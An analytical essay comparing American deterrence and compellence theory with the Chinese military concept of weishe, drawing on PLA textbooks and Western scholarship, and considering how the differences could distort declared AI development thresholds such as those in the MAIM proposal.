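# Differences between American and Chinese deterrence language, and how they could distort the reading of AI thresholds

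## Deterrence, compellence and declared AI thresholds

Deterrence is a threat meant to keep an adversary from doing something. Nuclear-armed states have relied on it since the early Cold War. It works only if the adversary receives, understands and believes the threat, and these conditions are hard to meet between the United States and China. Chinese officials use the term *weishe*, which translators render as "deterrence", though it covers more than the English word does. The two countries also disagree about whether a state gains strength by showing its capabilities or by hiding them, and each has misread the other's warnings in past crises.

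Since 2025, several American writers have proposed that the American and Chinese governments deter each other from certain kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) development by declaring in advance which kinds would bring a response. These warnings would have to cross the same gaps in language and belief as earlier deterrent threats. Some of the danger would come from misunderstanding, which better translation or more talks might reduce. The rest would come from the two governments wanting incompatible things, which better translation would not change.

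### Two kinds of threat

The American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence from compellence in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Compellence is a more active kind of threat, which presses an adversary to do something, or to stop and undo what it is already doing. Schelling supplied the term because English had no settled word for this.

Deterrence and compellence differ in timing and in who has to move first. A government that deters puts its threat in place and waits. Schelling's example is the Western garrison in West Berlin during the Cold War. It was clear what the garrison was there to resist, and nothing had to happen as long as the Soviet side stayed put. A government that compels has to act first and keep up the pressure until the other side gives way, so it needs to set a deadline and say how much it wants. "Stop where you are"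 is clear enough, but "go back" leaves unclear how far. In June 1945, after French troops had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans, President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley. This was compellence, and it worked partly because the demand named a specific place to leave.

Compellence often fails. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020), an introduction for military officers, cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35 percent of the time. Pride is part of the reason, because a government that has been compelled gives way publicly, while one that has been deterred can say it never meant to attack. That deniability also makes deterrence hard to study, since when no attack comes, nobody outside the adversary's leadership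 can be sure that the threat was the cause.

Schelling also identified a case between deterrence and compellence. A threat to make an opponent stop something it is already doing, such as overflights or a blockade, sounds like deterrence ("don't") but works in some ways like compellence, because the opponent must change course and the question of a deadline arises again. AI development is already under way in the same sense. A warning against starting a project and a warning against continuing one can use nearly the same words but require very different actions.

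Schelling and Biddle use "coercion" to cover both deterrence and compellence, while other authors use it for compellence alone. *Evolving Chinese Thinking About Deterrence* (Cheng, 2017) quotes the strategist Glenn Snyder, who treats deterrence as dissuasion and contrasts it with "the power to coerce or compel". Cheng also uses the narrow sense in writing that *weishe* embodies "both dissuasion and coercion". In Schelling's sense, coercion would already include dissuasion. The wide sense is more useful, but readers need to be told when a quotation relies on the narrow one.

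American usage is inconsistent even within the US government. Biddle describes a draft of the US military's main doctrine publication that used "compellence" for what Schelling called brute force, which means directly seizing or destroying something and leaving the adversary no decision to make. Given this confusion within one government, a mismatch between English and Chinese terms is unsurprising.

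### The condition, with numbers

Deterrence rests on a comparison in the adversary's mind. In its simplest form, the adversary holds back when

*p* × *C* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of punishment as the adversary sees it, *C* is what the punishment would cost it, and *G* is what it expects to gain by acting.

Suppose a state is thinking of seizing a disputed island that it values at 40 units. Its rival has threatened a punishment that would inflict a loss of 100. If the state puts the chance of punishment at one half, the expected loss is 50, which is more than the island is worth to it, so it does not attack. Now suppose the warning reached the state in a weak translation, or through an official whom it does not take seriously, and it puts the chance at 30 percent. The expected loss falls to 30, and it seizes the island. The rival's forces, plans and resolve are the same in both cases,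 and only the state's estimate of the chance of punishment differs.

By the same arithmetic, even a certain punishment of 100 will not deter a state that values the island at 120. The two sides may then fight even if they understand each other perfectly.

This model is crude. It assumes leaders judge options by their average outcome, but a cautious leadership might hold back at odds on which a frightened one might gamble. It also assigns numbers to things nobody can measure. Still, it separates the quantities that a bad signal can distort (especially *p*, but also *C*) from the one that depends mostly on what the adversary wants.

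One piece is missing from it. As Schelling put it, "the object of a threat is to give somebody a choice", and there is no choice if the blow will fall regardless. "One more step and I shoot" needs the unspoken second half, that whoever stops will not be shot. Call *q* the chance, again as the target sees it, that punishment comes even if it complies. The condition becomes

(*p* − *q*) × *C* > *G*

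In the first island example, the state would gain 40 by acting, punishment would cost it 100, and it believes the chance of punishment, *p*, is one half. If it also thinks there is a 20 percent chance, *q*, that its rival will strike whatever it does, restraint reduces its expected cost by only 30. That is less than the gain of 40, so the threat fails. More belligerent language may not fix this, since it can raise *q* along with *p*. Schelling warned that a threat can even backfire, because an enemy who believes an attack is coming anyway has a reason to do the forbidden thing sooner.

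Assurances are easier to give in deterrence, because each year without incident confirms them. In compellence, the target has to wonder whether giving in to one demand will lead to another. Schelling thought that Western governments, used to deterrence, tended to forget about assurances, explaining at length what they would do if the other side misbehaved but saying too little about what behaviour would satisfy them.

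### Where a signal can fail

Between one government's intention and another government's belief lie several steps, and a threat can go wrong at any of them.

A sender may fail to communicate a threat clearly because it has not decided what it means or prefers not to say. President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles were deliberately ambiguous about Quemoy, an island held by Chiang Kai-shek's forces just off the Chinese coast. They announced that the American response to an attack there would depend on whether it looked like a prelude to an assault on Taiwan. Biddle allows that vagueness can occasionally help deterrence, though it hurts compellence.

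Less than six weeks before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet government declared that an attack on Cuba would begin "the unleashing of war". The phrase is very strong on its own, but Schelling points out that it appeared without special emphasis in a long, argumentative statement, which left readers room to discount it.

The next step is translation, where lost meaning is hardest to notice. Cheng notes that Chinese writers themselves translate *weishe* as "deterrence". An American reader therefore sees a familiar word and has no reason to question it.

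How a message is read also depends on who delivers it, where, and whether others in the same government contradict it. Biddle sees this as a persistent difficulty for democracies, because their several centres of power all speak at once. Governments also signal through actions, and if troop movements contradict speeches, the target has to choose which to believe.

Last, the recipient interprets a message through beliefs it already holds. Biddle draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who urged analysts to ask whether the two sides assess the stakes and the credibility of threats in the same way. In the 1960s American planners tried to coerce North Vietnam over a stake they considered limited. Hanoi did not consider it limited, and held out until winning would have required more than Washington was willing to sacrifice. Clearer wording would have helped the Americans little, because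 their error concerned *G*.

### Declared AI thresholds and MAIM

A declared AI threshold is a government's public or private statement that a named kind of AI development by a rival would bring a response. Writers on the subject usually call this a "red line". The statement need not specify what the response would be. A general statement that AI is dangerous, or that the country intends to lead in it, does not qualify.

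The best-known proposal that would require such thresholds is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published it in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restated it later that year in reply to critics. The proposal concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities across nearly all cognitive tasks. A state with sole control of such a system might be able to dominate all others, perhaps even neutralising their nuclear weapons, and a state that built one and lost control of it would endanger everybody. Rivals would see either prospect as a threat to their survival, and MAIM's proponents expect them to threaten sabotage before the project could finish.

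The means range from covert interference with training through cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja think these would work, at least for now, because frontier data centres are too large and too hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. But nuclear retaliation follows an attack, while a MAIM strike would come beforehand, to stop a project. The strike would be brute force in Schelling's sense, and the rival's expectation of it would be the deterrent. To keep that expectation from leading to war, Hendrycks and Khoja recommend a graded ladder of sabotage, talks to clarify red lines, and inspection or other means of verification.

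Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy, each generation designing the next. They concede that a threat tied to an empty label such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas) would not shape a rival's expectations, but they deny that red lines must be precise from the start. They note that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. They add that courts manage well enough with imprecise words like "reasonable".

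Both comparisons are weak. Nobody can tell why an attack on the grid did not happen, and "reasonable" works in law because a judge eventually decides what it means, for parties who both accept the ruling. Washington and Beijing have no such judge. Hendrycks and Khoja propose continuing dialogue, with early, limited sabotage as the fallback message if talks fail. But a government that never understood where the line was would see the sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

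So the scheme leans heavily on each side knowing what the other will not tolerate. David Abecassis makes this explicit in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, a critical essay of April 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit. Of the seven conditions that he sets for successful deterrence, one is that the deterrer can communicate the red line clearly, and another is that the cost of the threatened response exceeds the net gain from crossing it. He doubts that MAIM meets the test of cost, since sabotage would probably only delay a project while the prize might be permanent dominance. (Whether anyone could observe a crossing is a separate dispute.)

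A simple game shows how a threat of sabotage can fail to deter a government that misses the warning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Racing alone is worth 4, joint restraint 3, a joint race 2, and holding back while the other side races 0. Suppose each government expects sabotage to take 3 units from any racer. Racing alone is then worth 1 and a joint race −1, so restraint is better whatever the other side does. If one government misses the warning and expects to lose only half a unit, racing still looks better to it (3.5 against 3 if the other side holds back, and 1.5 against 0 if the other side races). The sabotage losses are added here for illustration. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of their payoffs to matter, and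 they reject the premise of the dilemma, arguing that a race would be in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's.

No government is publicly known to have formally declared an AI threshold as of early December 2026. American leaders have instead talked about winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The paper judges that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The US government may still be working out its position. According to *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026), a new federal task force has 120 days to advise on the government's role in advanced AI, reportedly including how it should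 respond to AI incidents. This advice may or may not cover a rival's projects. Either government could already have privately warned the other of a threshold, but the public record cannot show whether this has happened.

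## What weishe means in Chinese military writing

Senior officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, study *weishe* in textbooks called the *Science of Military Strategy*. The Academy of Military Sciences produced the 2013 edition, and the PLA National Defense University produced the 2020 edition. The standard definition comes from Chapter 8 of the 2020 edition, which covers "strategic *weishe*" and defines it as a form of military struggle. A state with strong forces displays them and its resolve to use them, so that the other side faces losses that outweigh its gains or that it could not bear. The other side then has to back down, compromise or submit.

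In this account, strategic *weishe* can either stop the other side from doing something or force it to do something. An English-speaking strategist would call the first deterrence and the second compellence. The Chinese authors also distinguish the two, using the verb *ezhi* for stopping and *xiepo* for forcing, but they treat the difference as minor. They write that both functions amount to making the other side submit to one's will.

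Two generals, Peng Guangqian and Yao Youzhi, used almost the same formula in a 2005 edition, and Dean Cheng drew American military readers' attention to it in 2011. In their English version, the second function is to "persuade" the opponent of what it ought to do. This is milder than the "coerce" of the 2020 translation, though the difference may come only from the translators. Other PLA books that Cheng collected are blunter, and two of them describe uses of *weishe* that few English speakers would call deterrence. In a 2004 book, one purpose of *weishe* is to shake the other side's will to resist, and so gain what would otherwise have taken a war. In a 2002 teaching text, an attacker can use *weishe* by convincing a defender that resistance would bring too many losses.

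Chinese authors differ in how broadly they use *weishe*. Kaufman and Waidelich (2023), in *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence*, examined about four dozen Chinese publications, mostly from 2017 to 2022. Some authors, such as Zhang Wenzong of a Beijing think tank, use *weishe* only for scaring an adversary out of an action, which is deterrence as Schelling defined it. Many others use it for compellence as well. A foreign reader therefore has to work out from context which sense a Chinese author intends.

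### What makes weishe work

According to the PLA National Defense University, effective *weishe* needs strength, determination and communication. The university's definition of strength covers much more than weapons. "Hard power" includes territory, population, the economy, and science and technology, with military force at the core, while diplomacy, culture and national cohesion amplify it as "soft power". Determination makes the threat believable. Communication must convey strength and determination quickly and accurately enough for the opponent to understand them. In the earlier inequality, strength sets the cost of punishment, *C*, while determination and communication raise its perceived probability, *p*.

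Little of this is unique to China. Kaufman and Waidelich found that Chinese authors often credit the three requirements to Henry Kissinger. Most of those who rank the requirements put capability first. Yang Yuan, of the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, disagreed in 2021, arguing that when loss of control would ruin both sides, the side willing to run more of that risk can force concessions. Yang added that American interests in regional disputes are often "not really critical". An official who accepted this argument would discount American warnings about such disputes, even if American forces were strong and the wording was clear.

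The PLA National Defense University adds that the two sides must reason in similar ways, a condition that strength alone cannot meet. *Weishe* can work if both want to avoid war and limit their losses, but it probably will not if one leadership is determined to fight however great its losses. According to the chapter, a sender should spell out the consequences, mark the limit of its tolerance as a line the opponent must not cross, and say what the opponent will get in return for changing course. The promised reward gives the opponent a reason to comply, but it is not quite the assurance Schelling wanted, because it does not rule out punishment afterwards. The best time to send the message is while the opponent is still weighing its options.

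### From Mao to Xi

The concept of weishe has broadened as China's forces have grown. In *Understanding Weishe*, an article published by the US Marine Corps University, Rice (2025) divides its history into three periods. Under Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping, the aim was to stop wars on China's borders, from Korea in 1950 to Vietnam in 1979, spreading into China. China prepared visibly for war and built nuclear weapons to end its rivals' monopoly. It also relied on People's War, the mobilisation of the whole population to fight an invader alongside the army. Chinese strategists credit People's War with deterring a Soviet invasion during the border clashes of the 1960s, though this is hard to verify.

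American and Chinese readers could interpret the same words very differently, as one of Mao's remarks shows. Mao said that the American atomic bomb could not scare the Chinese people, and that if the United States invaded with planes and atomic bombs, China would win with "millet and rifles". Rice reports that the US State Department took this as an expression of faith in China's revolutionary spirit. Yuan Zhengling, a researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences, later treated it as an early and successful use of *weishe* that drew on People's War and China's size.

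Yuan identifies a deterrent message that is missing from the American reading. Mao was telling Washington, without an explicit threat, that nuclear punishment would not break China and that an invasion would fail. But Yuan, writing around 2002, applied a label that came after the event. Calling the remark successful also assumes that American leaders might otherwise have attacked, and Rice offers no evidence that they would have.

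Jiang Zemin, who led the PLA through the 1990s, raised *weishe* to the strategic level. Rice infers that Jiang thought the PLA was relatively weak and therefore relied on "comprehensive national power", the Chinese term for a country's combined economic, political, military, cultural and technological strength. Jiang also wanted conventional forces that could make credible threats of their own, and believed that *weishe* requires the same preparation as winning a war. PLA thinking still differs on this point from the view that some weapons exist only to prevent their use.

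In the third period, from Hu Jintao's later years into Xi Jinping's rule, the PLA emphasized conventional forces linked by information systems and added space and computer networks. It aimed to protect China's "period of strategic opportunities", the Party's phrase for years in which China could develop without a major outside threat. Rice's evidence for this aim comes from the 2013 textbook, when Xi had barely taken office, and some of it is now out of date. Kevin Rudd, a China scholar and former Australian prime minister, points out in a lecture (Rudd (2024), in *China’s Ideological Framework for Strategic Decision-Making*) that Xi cut the phrase from the report to the 2022 Party Congress. The same report called on the PLA to build a strong "strategic *weishe* force system".

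"Strategic" here refers to the level of the aim. Kaufman and Waidelich write that strategic *weishe* serves broad, long-term national goals, mainly through the use or threat of military force, while more limited kinds might only block a particular operation. "Integrated" *weishe* (*zhengti weishe*, literally "whole" *weishe*) gives economic, diplomatic and other non-military pressure a more active role and coordinates it with military pressure. Rice concludes that integrated *weishe* and the "system" of strategic *weishe* are two names for the same thing.

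American officials also have a concept called "integrated deterrence". Chinese authors generally describe the American concept as *zonghe* or *yitihua*, and Rice did not find them using those adjectives for the Chinese one. The difference is lost in English, where both concepts are called "integrated". *Modernizing Deterrence* (2023), by Babin, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, for instance, calls China's posture "integrated strategic deterrence". A reader could easily assume that the two governments have the same doctrine.

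### Five domains, and how the mix changes

The PLA National Defense University names five domains of *weishe*: nuclear, conventional, space, information and People's War. It describes nuclear weapons and People's War as China's basic means of *weishe*. Nuclear *weishe* has three levels. At the maximum, a state can threaten to disarm its opponent in a single massive strike. At the middle level, it has "enough" weapons to do unbearable damage. At the minimum, it threatens a few cities. Opponents may doubt the threat at all three levels because nuclear weapons are so destructive and retaliation is so likely.

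Conventional threats are easier to believe than nuclear ones because conventional force is easier to control. Rice stresses that conventional and nuclear forces depend on each other, since in PLA thinking a credible nuclear force lets China apply conventional pressure without much fear of nuclear blackmail.

In space, the methods range from jamming a satellite to destroying it. Many satellites serve both civilian and military users, so Rice thinks a commercial network such as Starlink would be a likely target. Information *weishe* includes malicious software, electronic attack and the destruction of databases. The university notes that the source of such an attack is hard to trace and that its effects can spread beyond the intended target. Both features make such an attack a poor way to send a clear message, although that conclusion does not appear in the chapter.

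China relies more on military *weishe* as war comes closer. In peacetime, it shapes events through its economy and diplomacy, backed by military strength. In a crisis, military *weishe* is meant to stop the other side from going further, or make it give up its aims, while putting the PLA in a good position for the first battle if war comes anyway. An opponent watching these preparations would have trouble telling whether China was trying to prevent a war or to gain an advantage at the start of one.

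*Weishe* continues after fighting begins. The PLA National Defense University describes "surgical" strikes in a local war as a use of strategic *weishe*, because a small battle can persuade the enemy to stop fighting. Western strategists have a related idea, intra-war deterrence, in which the threat of escalation keeps a war limited. The Chinese concept is broader because the attack itself can be the *weishe*.

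### Eight activities

The 2020 chapter sets out eight ways of carrying out *weishe*, which the table lists in their original order. The last column shows how an English speaker would probably classify each one. The Chinese authors do not classify them this way.

| Activity | What it can include | Nearest English description |
|---|---|---|
| Creating an atmosphere of war | Leaders' statements that they will fight; mobilisation orders; evacuation of civilians near the front | Deterrence at first, then preparation for war |
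| Displaying advanced weapons | Parades, weapons tests, live firing | Deterrence |
| Holding military exercises | Large or small drills, alone or with other countries, in public or half in secret | Deterrence, or compellence if a demand comes with them |
| Adjusting deployments | Massing troops, sending supplies forward, moving nuclear weapons around | Either deterrence or compellence |
| Raising combat readiness | Announcing a higher alert, more patrols, local mobilisation | Either deterrence or compellence |
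| Information attacks | Jamming satellites and early-warning aircraft, replacing television programmes, cyberattacks | Compellence, and in serious cases an act of war |
| Restrictive operations | Closing areas of sea and air, close reconnaissance, threatening shipping routes | Compellence, or an act of war if it amounts to a blockade |
| Warning strikes | A few missiles or air strikes on isolated military or political targets | An act of war |

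Rice reads this as a scale of rising intensity. The university says that commanders can combine the numbered activities to produce different levels of pressure, but never that the numbers measure intensity. Rice relies largely on more specialised PLA books, which explicitly describe rising levels of intensity. One divides air force *weishe* into low-intensity displays, medium-intensity pressure and high-intensity small strikes, and advises commanders to start low and escalate only if that fails. A set of lectures on space operations also recommends escalating gradually, and warns commanders to leave the adversary a way to make concessions. Creating an atmosphere of war comes first on the list but has its own scale, from speeches to full mobilisation.

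So the order of the scale is fairly certain at the two ends, with displays at the bottom and strikes at the top. It is less certain in the middle, where a mistake could be dangerous. Information attacks are sixth, below closing a stretch of sea. They include attacks on an enemy's command, early-warning and missile-defence systems, which American commanders might take for the start of a much larger attack. If Chinese officers regard such attacks as milder than a no-fly zone, the two sides would disagree badly about how far a crisis had gone. If the order is only a list and not a ranking, we can't tell from the chapter how serious they think these attacks are.

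*Weishe* also covers actions between peace and war, for which English has no settled word. PLA authors class it as "quasi-war", along with border control, no-fly zones and limited strikes. The PLA National Defense University insists that a warning strike is meant to show what the PLA could do, not to start a war, and tells commanders to keep the attack small and choose targets that will not hurt civilians. The country hit would probably not distinguish between a warning strike and an act of war.

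The missile firings of August 2022 were one step short of that. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei, the PLA Rocket Force fired conventional missiles over Taiwan and into nearby waters, some of them inside Japan's exclusive economic zone. The Rocket Force has its own four steps: showing missile units in the media, test launches not aimed at a particular country, "indirect" strikes, and "direct" strikes. An indirect strike sends a missile into, over or near a particular country's territory or assets. Rice puts the August 2022 firings in this category, and China's test of an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in September 2024 one step lower.

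China's 2022 missile firings could not have prevented Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, because she had already left. They may have been meant to discourage the next visit, which would be deterrence, or to push Taipei and Washington into changing existing policies, which would be compellence. The word *weishe* covers both, and a missile's flight path does not show which was intended.

The Zhuhai air show, where the air force shows off new aircraft, is low-intensity *weishe* in Rice's scheme. The large, repeated flights into Taiwan's air defence identification zone are medium-intensity, and Rice thinks "compellent" or "coercive" describes them better than "deterrent". Keeping air force brigades at forward airfields after an exercise would be another step up, towards deployment for battle.

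Two of Rice's placements look doubtful. Rice counts China's 2007 test of an anti-satellite weapon as an exercise in space and so ranks it only medium to low in intensity, but the head of the US Space Force has called the test a "pivot point". Rice also suggests that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that gained lasting access to the networks of critical American infrastructure, may be information *weishe* of medium to low intensity. But *weishe* requires communication, and the hackers were hiding. Unless Beijing wanted the Americans to find the intrusion, it looks more like preparation for sabotage in a future war. Its discovery may have frightened American officials, as *weishe* aims to do, but that alone does not show that anyone intended a signal.

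### A means to political ends

Chinese authors often say that they treat *weishe* as a tool while Americans treat deterrence as a goal. The PLA National Defense University argues that deterrence is a whole strategy for the United States, whereas China's strategy is "active defence", with *weishe* as "just a means". Cheng reached a similar view from the American side. US officials talk about deterring attacks in space or cyberspace as a goal in itself. Chinese authors write less about preventing attacks in space than about using space weapons to help China get its way on Earth, for instance over Taiwan.

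The contrast affects how each side would judge success. A quiet year is a success if deterrence is the goal, but if *weishe* is a means to a further goal, a quiet year in which Taiwan moves further from Beijing is a failure and a reason to apply more pressure. However, Kaufman and Waidelich find that many Chinese authors see strategic *weishe* as serving long-term strategic stability, a condition in which rivals have no incentive to start a nuclear war or an arms race. American strategists would share that aim.

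The university's version is also partly polemical. It contrasts a just Chinese *weishe*, which never uses strength to press others, with an American kind that serves hegemony. Yet the same chapter defines *weishe* as forcing others to back down, and recommends threatening their shipping routes. The two claims can be reconciled if pressure counts as defensive whenever it restores what is rightfully China's. Kaufman and Waidelich note that many Chinese authors do use *weishe* to mean changing an existing situation into what Beijing sees as the legitimate status quo. Taiwan's government would see the same pressure as an attempt to overturn the status quo.

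### What the texts contain on AI

The 2020 chapter by the PLA National Defense University says little about AI. It mentions AI by name once, saying that information technology and AI have given new vigour to People's War, and refers in passing to "intelligentised" conditions, the PLA's term for warfare shaped by AI. It does not treat AI as a sixth domain or list activities for it. But it says that the types of *weishe* expand with science and technology, so the list of domains is open. It also counts scientific and technological strength as hard power, so a national lead in AI would add to China's *weishe* even before the PLA put AI into a weapon.

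In its 2022 report, the Party called for a strategic *weishe* force system and, in the same passage, for faster development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". Some PLA authors write of "intelligent *weishe*", and Rice expects any new domain to follow the familiar pattern, with displays at the lowest level and strikes at the highest. This is a guess based on older technologies, but a reasonable one because the PLA books have been so consistent over nearly twenty years.

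All of this concerns AI that China would use. The chapter doesn't discuss threatening a rival to stop its AI research. Its general advice on drawing a line the opponent must not cross could apply, but PLA officers would have to decide for themselves where to draw it.

### What textbooks can show about decisions

*In Their Own Words*, a US Air Force series of translations from the China Aerospace Studies Institute, presents the 2020 textbook as a "capstone document" on China's military strategy. The textbook is good evidence of what the PLA teaches its senior officers, and so of the options they are likely to give the leadership, but much weaker evidence of which option the leadership would choose.

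For example, nobody could have predicted the scale of China's nuclear build-up from the 2020 chapter, which says that China should keep its forces limited and not repeat the Soviet Union's ruinous arms race. That year the US Department of Defense put China's nuclear stockpile in the low 200s and thought it might double by 2030. A year later, as Kaufman and Waidelich recount, the department expected at least 1,000 warheads by that date. The textbook also calls for an "effective" force, and a defender of the build-up could say that new American missile defences had raised the number of warheads this requires.

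China's leaders may not think in terms of deterrence or compellence at all. In a chapter of the volume by Babin and colleagues, Rachel Esplin Odell found that the Party's political guidance instead uses the language of "struggle" and of resolve in the face of challenges. The PLA is also not the main body that applies pressure outside military affairs. Odell suggests that this may explain why Beijing keeps up economic and diplomatic campaigns that hurt its image and fail to change the target's behaviour. A leader who values struggle may count such a campaign as a success because China stood firm. Rudd, who takes the Party's ideology very seriously as a guide to its conduct, still urges modesty about what outsiders can know of its leaders' strategic thinking.

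Translation also introduces errors. The institute's version of the 2020 textbook is a machine translation. Rice quotes several other PLA books from English versions and changes "deterrence" back to *weishe*, on the reasonable but unproven assumption that this was the original word. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published an English version of the 2020 chapter with the Chinese printed beside it, but it still contains a serious error. It says that Chinese *weishe* rests on "self-defense and pre-emptive measures", while the Chinese phrase, *houfa zhiren*, means gaining the upper hand by striking second. The same translation is correct on this point a few paragraphs earlier, but an American planner who relied on the faulty sentence would conclude that the PLA teaches its officers to strike first.

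## Can deterrence and compellence be told apart?

American strategists tend to regard deterrence as more legitimate than compellence because it only requires a rival to leave things as they are. Li Bin, a physicist and arms control scholar at Tsinghua University, thinks this reputation is often undeserved. In many conflicts the two sides disagree about what the status quo was, so a government can describe a threat as deterrence while using it to force a change. Li makes this argument briefly in *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons* (Li, 2015) and more fully in the introduction to *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (Li and Zhao, 2016).

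### Li's argument

Li begins with the view, common among American scholars, that a deterrent threat preserves the status quo and a compellent threat changes it. He thinks these definitions suit large, isolated conflicts. It is plainly deterrence when a country prevents a surprise nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate, and compellence when it uses its nuclear weapons to take a large piece of its rival's territory.

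But most conflicts are smaller than this, and large ones often grow out of small ones. Some territorial disputes have lasted for decades, and in the introduction to Li and Zhao, Li says it is almost impossible to establish which side caused the first change. Unless we know which side did, we can't tell whether a threat made during the dispute preserves or alters the status quo.

Escalation also makes deterrence and compellence hard to tell apart, because the same threat can look like either one depending on when an observer starts watching. Suppose one country invades part of another's territory with conventional forces. The victim prepares a counterattack, and the invader threatens to answer it with nuclear weapons. An observer who starts watching at this point sees deterrence, since the invader wants the victim to do nothing. An observer who has watched from the beginning sees a country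 using a nuclear threat to make the victim accept an invasion, which Li calls compellence.

According to Li, Chinese scholars see the issues in a conflict as connected and pay close attention to how it escalates, so they seldom separate deterrence from compellence. They use "nuclear deterrence" to mean what an American would call "nuclear coercion".

Li's remedy is to keep nuclear weapons out of small conflicts. A country that reserves the right to use them first could start a conventional war and then rely on them for protection, unlike a country that would use them only after a nuclear attack. China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, so the argument also defends Chinese policy. But the 2016 version of the argument is looser than the 2015 one, because it allows nuclear weapons a role in deterring "extremely damaging conventional strikes".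 A country that relied on them for this would have to be ready to use them first.

### Weishe as a criticism of American policy

American analysts have often blamed the confusion on translation. Cheng, writing for American officers in 2011, cited the Italian saying that translators are traitors. Li agrees that *weishe* is closer in meaning to "coercion" than to "deterrence", but denies that anyone made a mistake. He thinks the word conveys a justified worry that policies Americans call "nuclear deterrence" have compellent effects. The Chinese government expressed the same worry in a 1995 white paper, which criticised "nuclear deterrence based on the first use of nuclear weapons".

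The word also has a painful history. Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, explains in The Star's *As US rivalry intensifies, Chinese strategists call for new approach* (2024) that applying it to China's own nuclear policy was long taboo. In 1953, during the Korean War, President Eisenhower threatened China with nuclear weapons unless it agreed to negotiate an end to the fighting. Jiang compares this to a tyrant standing at the entrance to a village with a big stick, threatening unarmed people. Eisenhower was demanding that China do something, so Schelling would have called the threat compellence. One of the first American nuclear threats China experienced was therefore a kind that American theorists don't count as deterrence.

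Even so, a criticism of a policy can be fair without belonging in the translation of its name. American officials speak of "cyber deterrence" and "space deterrence". According to Jiang, some Chinese scholars associate the word with humiliation and bullying, and Beijing may conclude that Washington is preparing to coerce it and get ready for the worst. That conclusion may be right, but Chinese readers should be able to judge it from American conduct, which is harder when the translation already implies coercion.

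### Problems with the argument

Li's opening premise fits many American writers better than it fits Schelling. *Chinese Strategic Deterrence Frameworks* (Sundquist 2023), a paper for a project supporting US Strategic Command, distinguishes deterrence from compellence by whether a threat aims to keep or change the status quo, as Li does. Schelling distinguished them mainly by who has to make the first move.

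By this test, the nuclear-armed invader in Li's example is deterring, because it already holds the land and its rival has to move next. The invader took the land by brute force, and the nuclear threat protected that gain. The example shows that deterrence can serve aggression, which is a serious objection to treating "deterrent" as a synonym for "defensive", but it does not show that deterrence and compellence are the same.

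The example also differs from the small conflicts it is meant to illustrate. In a decades-old border dispute, the two sides may disagree about what happened, and historians could sometimes help. In the invasion example, everybody knows who invaded. The label changes only because one observer starts the story later than the other, and historians can't determine which starting point is right.

Li himself relies on the distinction when he writes that a policy of using nuclear weapons first in conventional conflicts "actually represents nuclear compellence rather than deterrence". This claim would be meaningless if nobody could tell the two apart. Chinese officers evidently can too. Their 2020 textbook has a separate verb for each, and UTS (2024), an analysis from the University of Technology Sydney, finds that PLA doctrine sets out deterrent and compellent postures in sequence, from peacetime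 through crisis to war.

The distinction is also useful because it helps to predict which threats will work. In War on the Rocks' *Peace Through Strength* (2017), Dennis Blasko, a former US Army attaché in Beijing, judges that China had so far succeeded in deterring Taiwan from independence, which required Taipei only not to act. He judges that China had failed to limit American military operations near its coast, which would have required Washington to stop something it was already doing. Schelling would have expected both results. But two cases are weak evidence, and Taipei may have had other reasons for restraint.

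Western theorists have also long known that deterrence and compellence can be hard to tell apart. Schelling wrote in 1966 that once fighting starts the difference "may disappear". In the Korean War, for example, American forces were often locally on the defensive in North Korea and on the offensive in South Korea. The Cuban missile crisis began with an American deterrent threat, which failed when the Soviet Union installed its missiles. President Kennedy then had to compel their removal, and chose a blockade partly because it worked like deterrence. Once the American ships were in place, they could wait, and the Soviet captains had to decide whether to sail on.

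Schelling and Li agree that deterrence and compellence can be hard to tell apart. Schelling thinks this happens when deterrence breaks down, while Li considers it the normal condition of international conflict. Who is closer to the truth depends on how many disputes have a baseline that both sides accept, and neither Schelling nor Li gives a count of such disputes.

### Doctrines more alike than their vocabulary

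Blasko sees "great commonality" between American and Chinese theories of deterrence. In War on the Rocks, he matches the Chinese requirements of strength, determination and communication to a formula used by Admiral Harry Harris, then head of the US Pacific Command:

Capability × Resolve × Signaling = Deterrence

Because the terms are multiplied, there is no deterrence if any of them is zero. Rice insists on keeping *weishe* untranslated but concedes that its foundations are "not so dissimilar" to those of classic Western theory.

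This agreement does not settle the dispute with Li. A compellent threat also needs strength, resolve and communication, so two governments could share the formula and still disagree about whether preventing an action differs from forcing one. The two countries also did not arrive at the formula independently, since Chinese authors often credit Kissinger with it.

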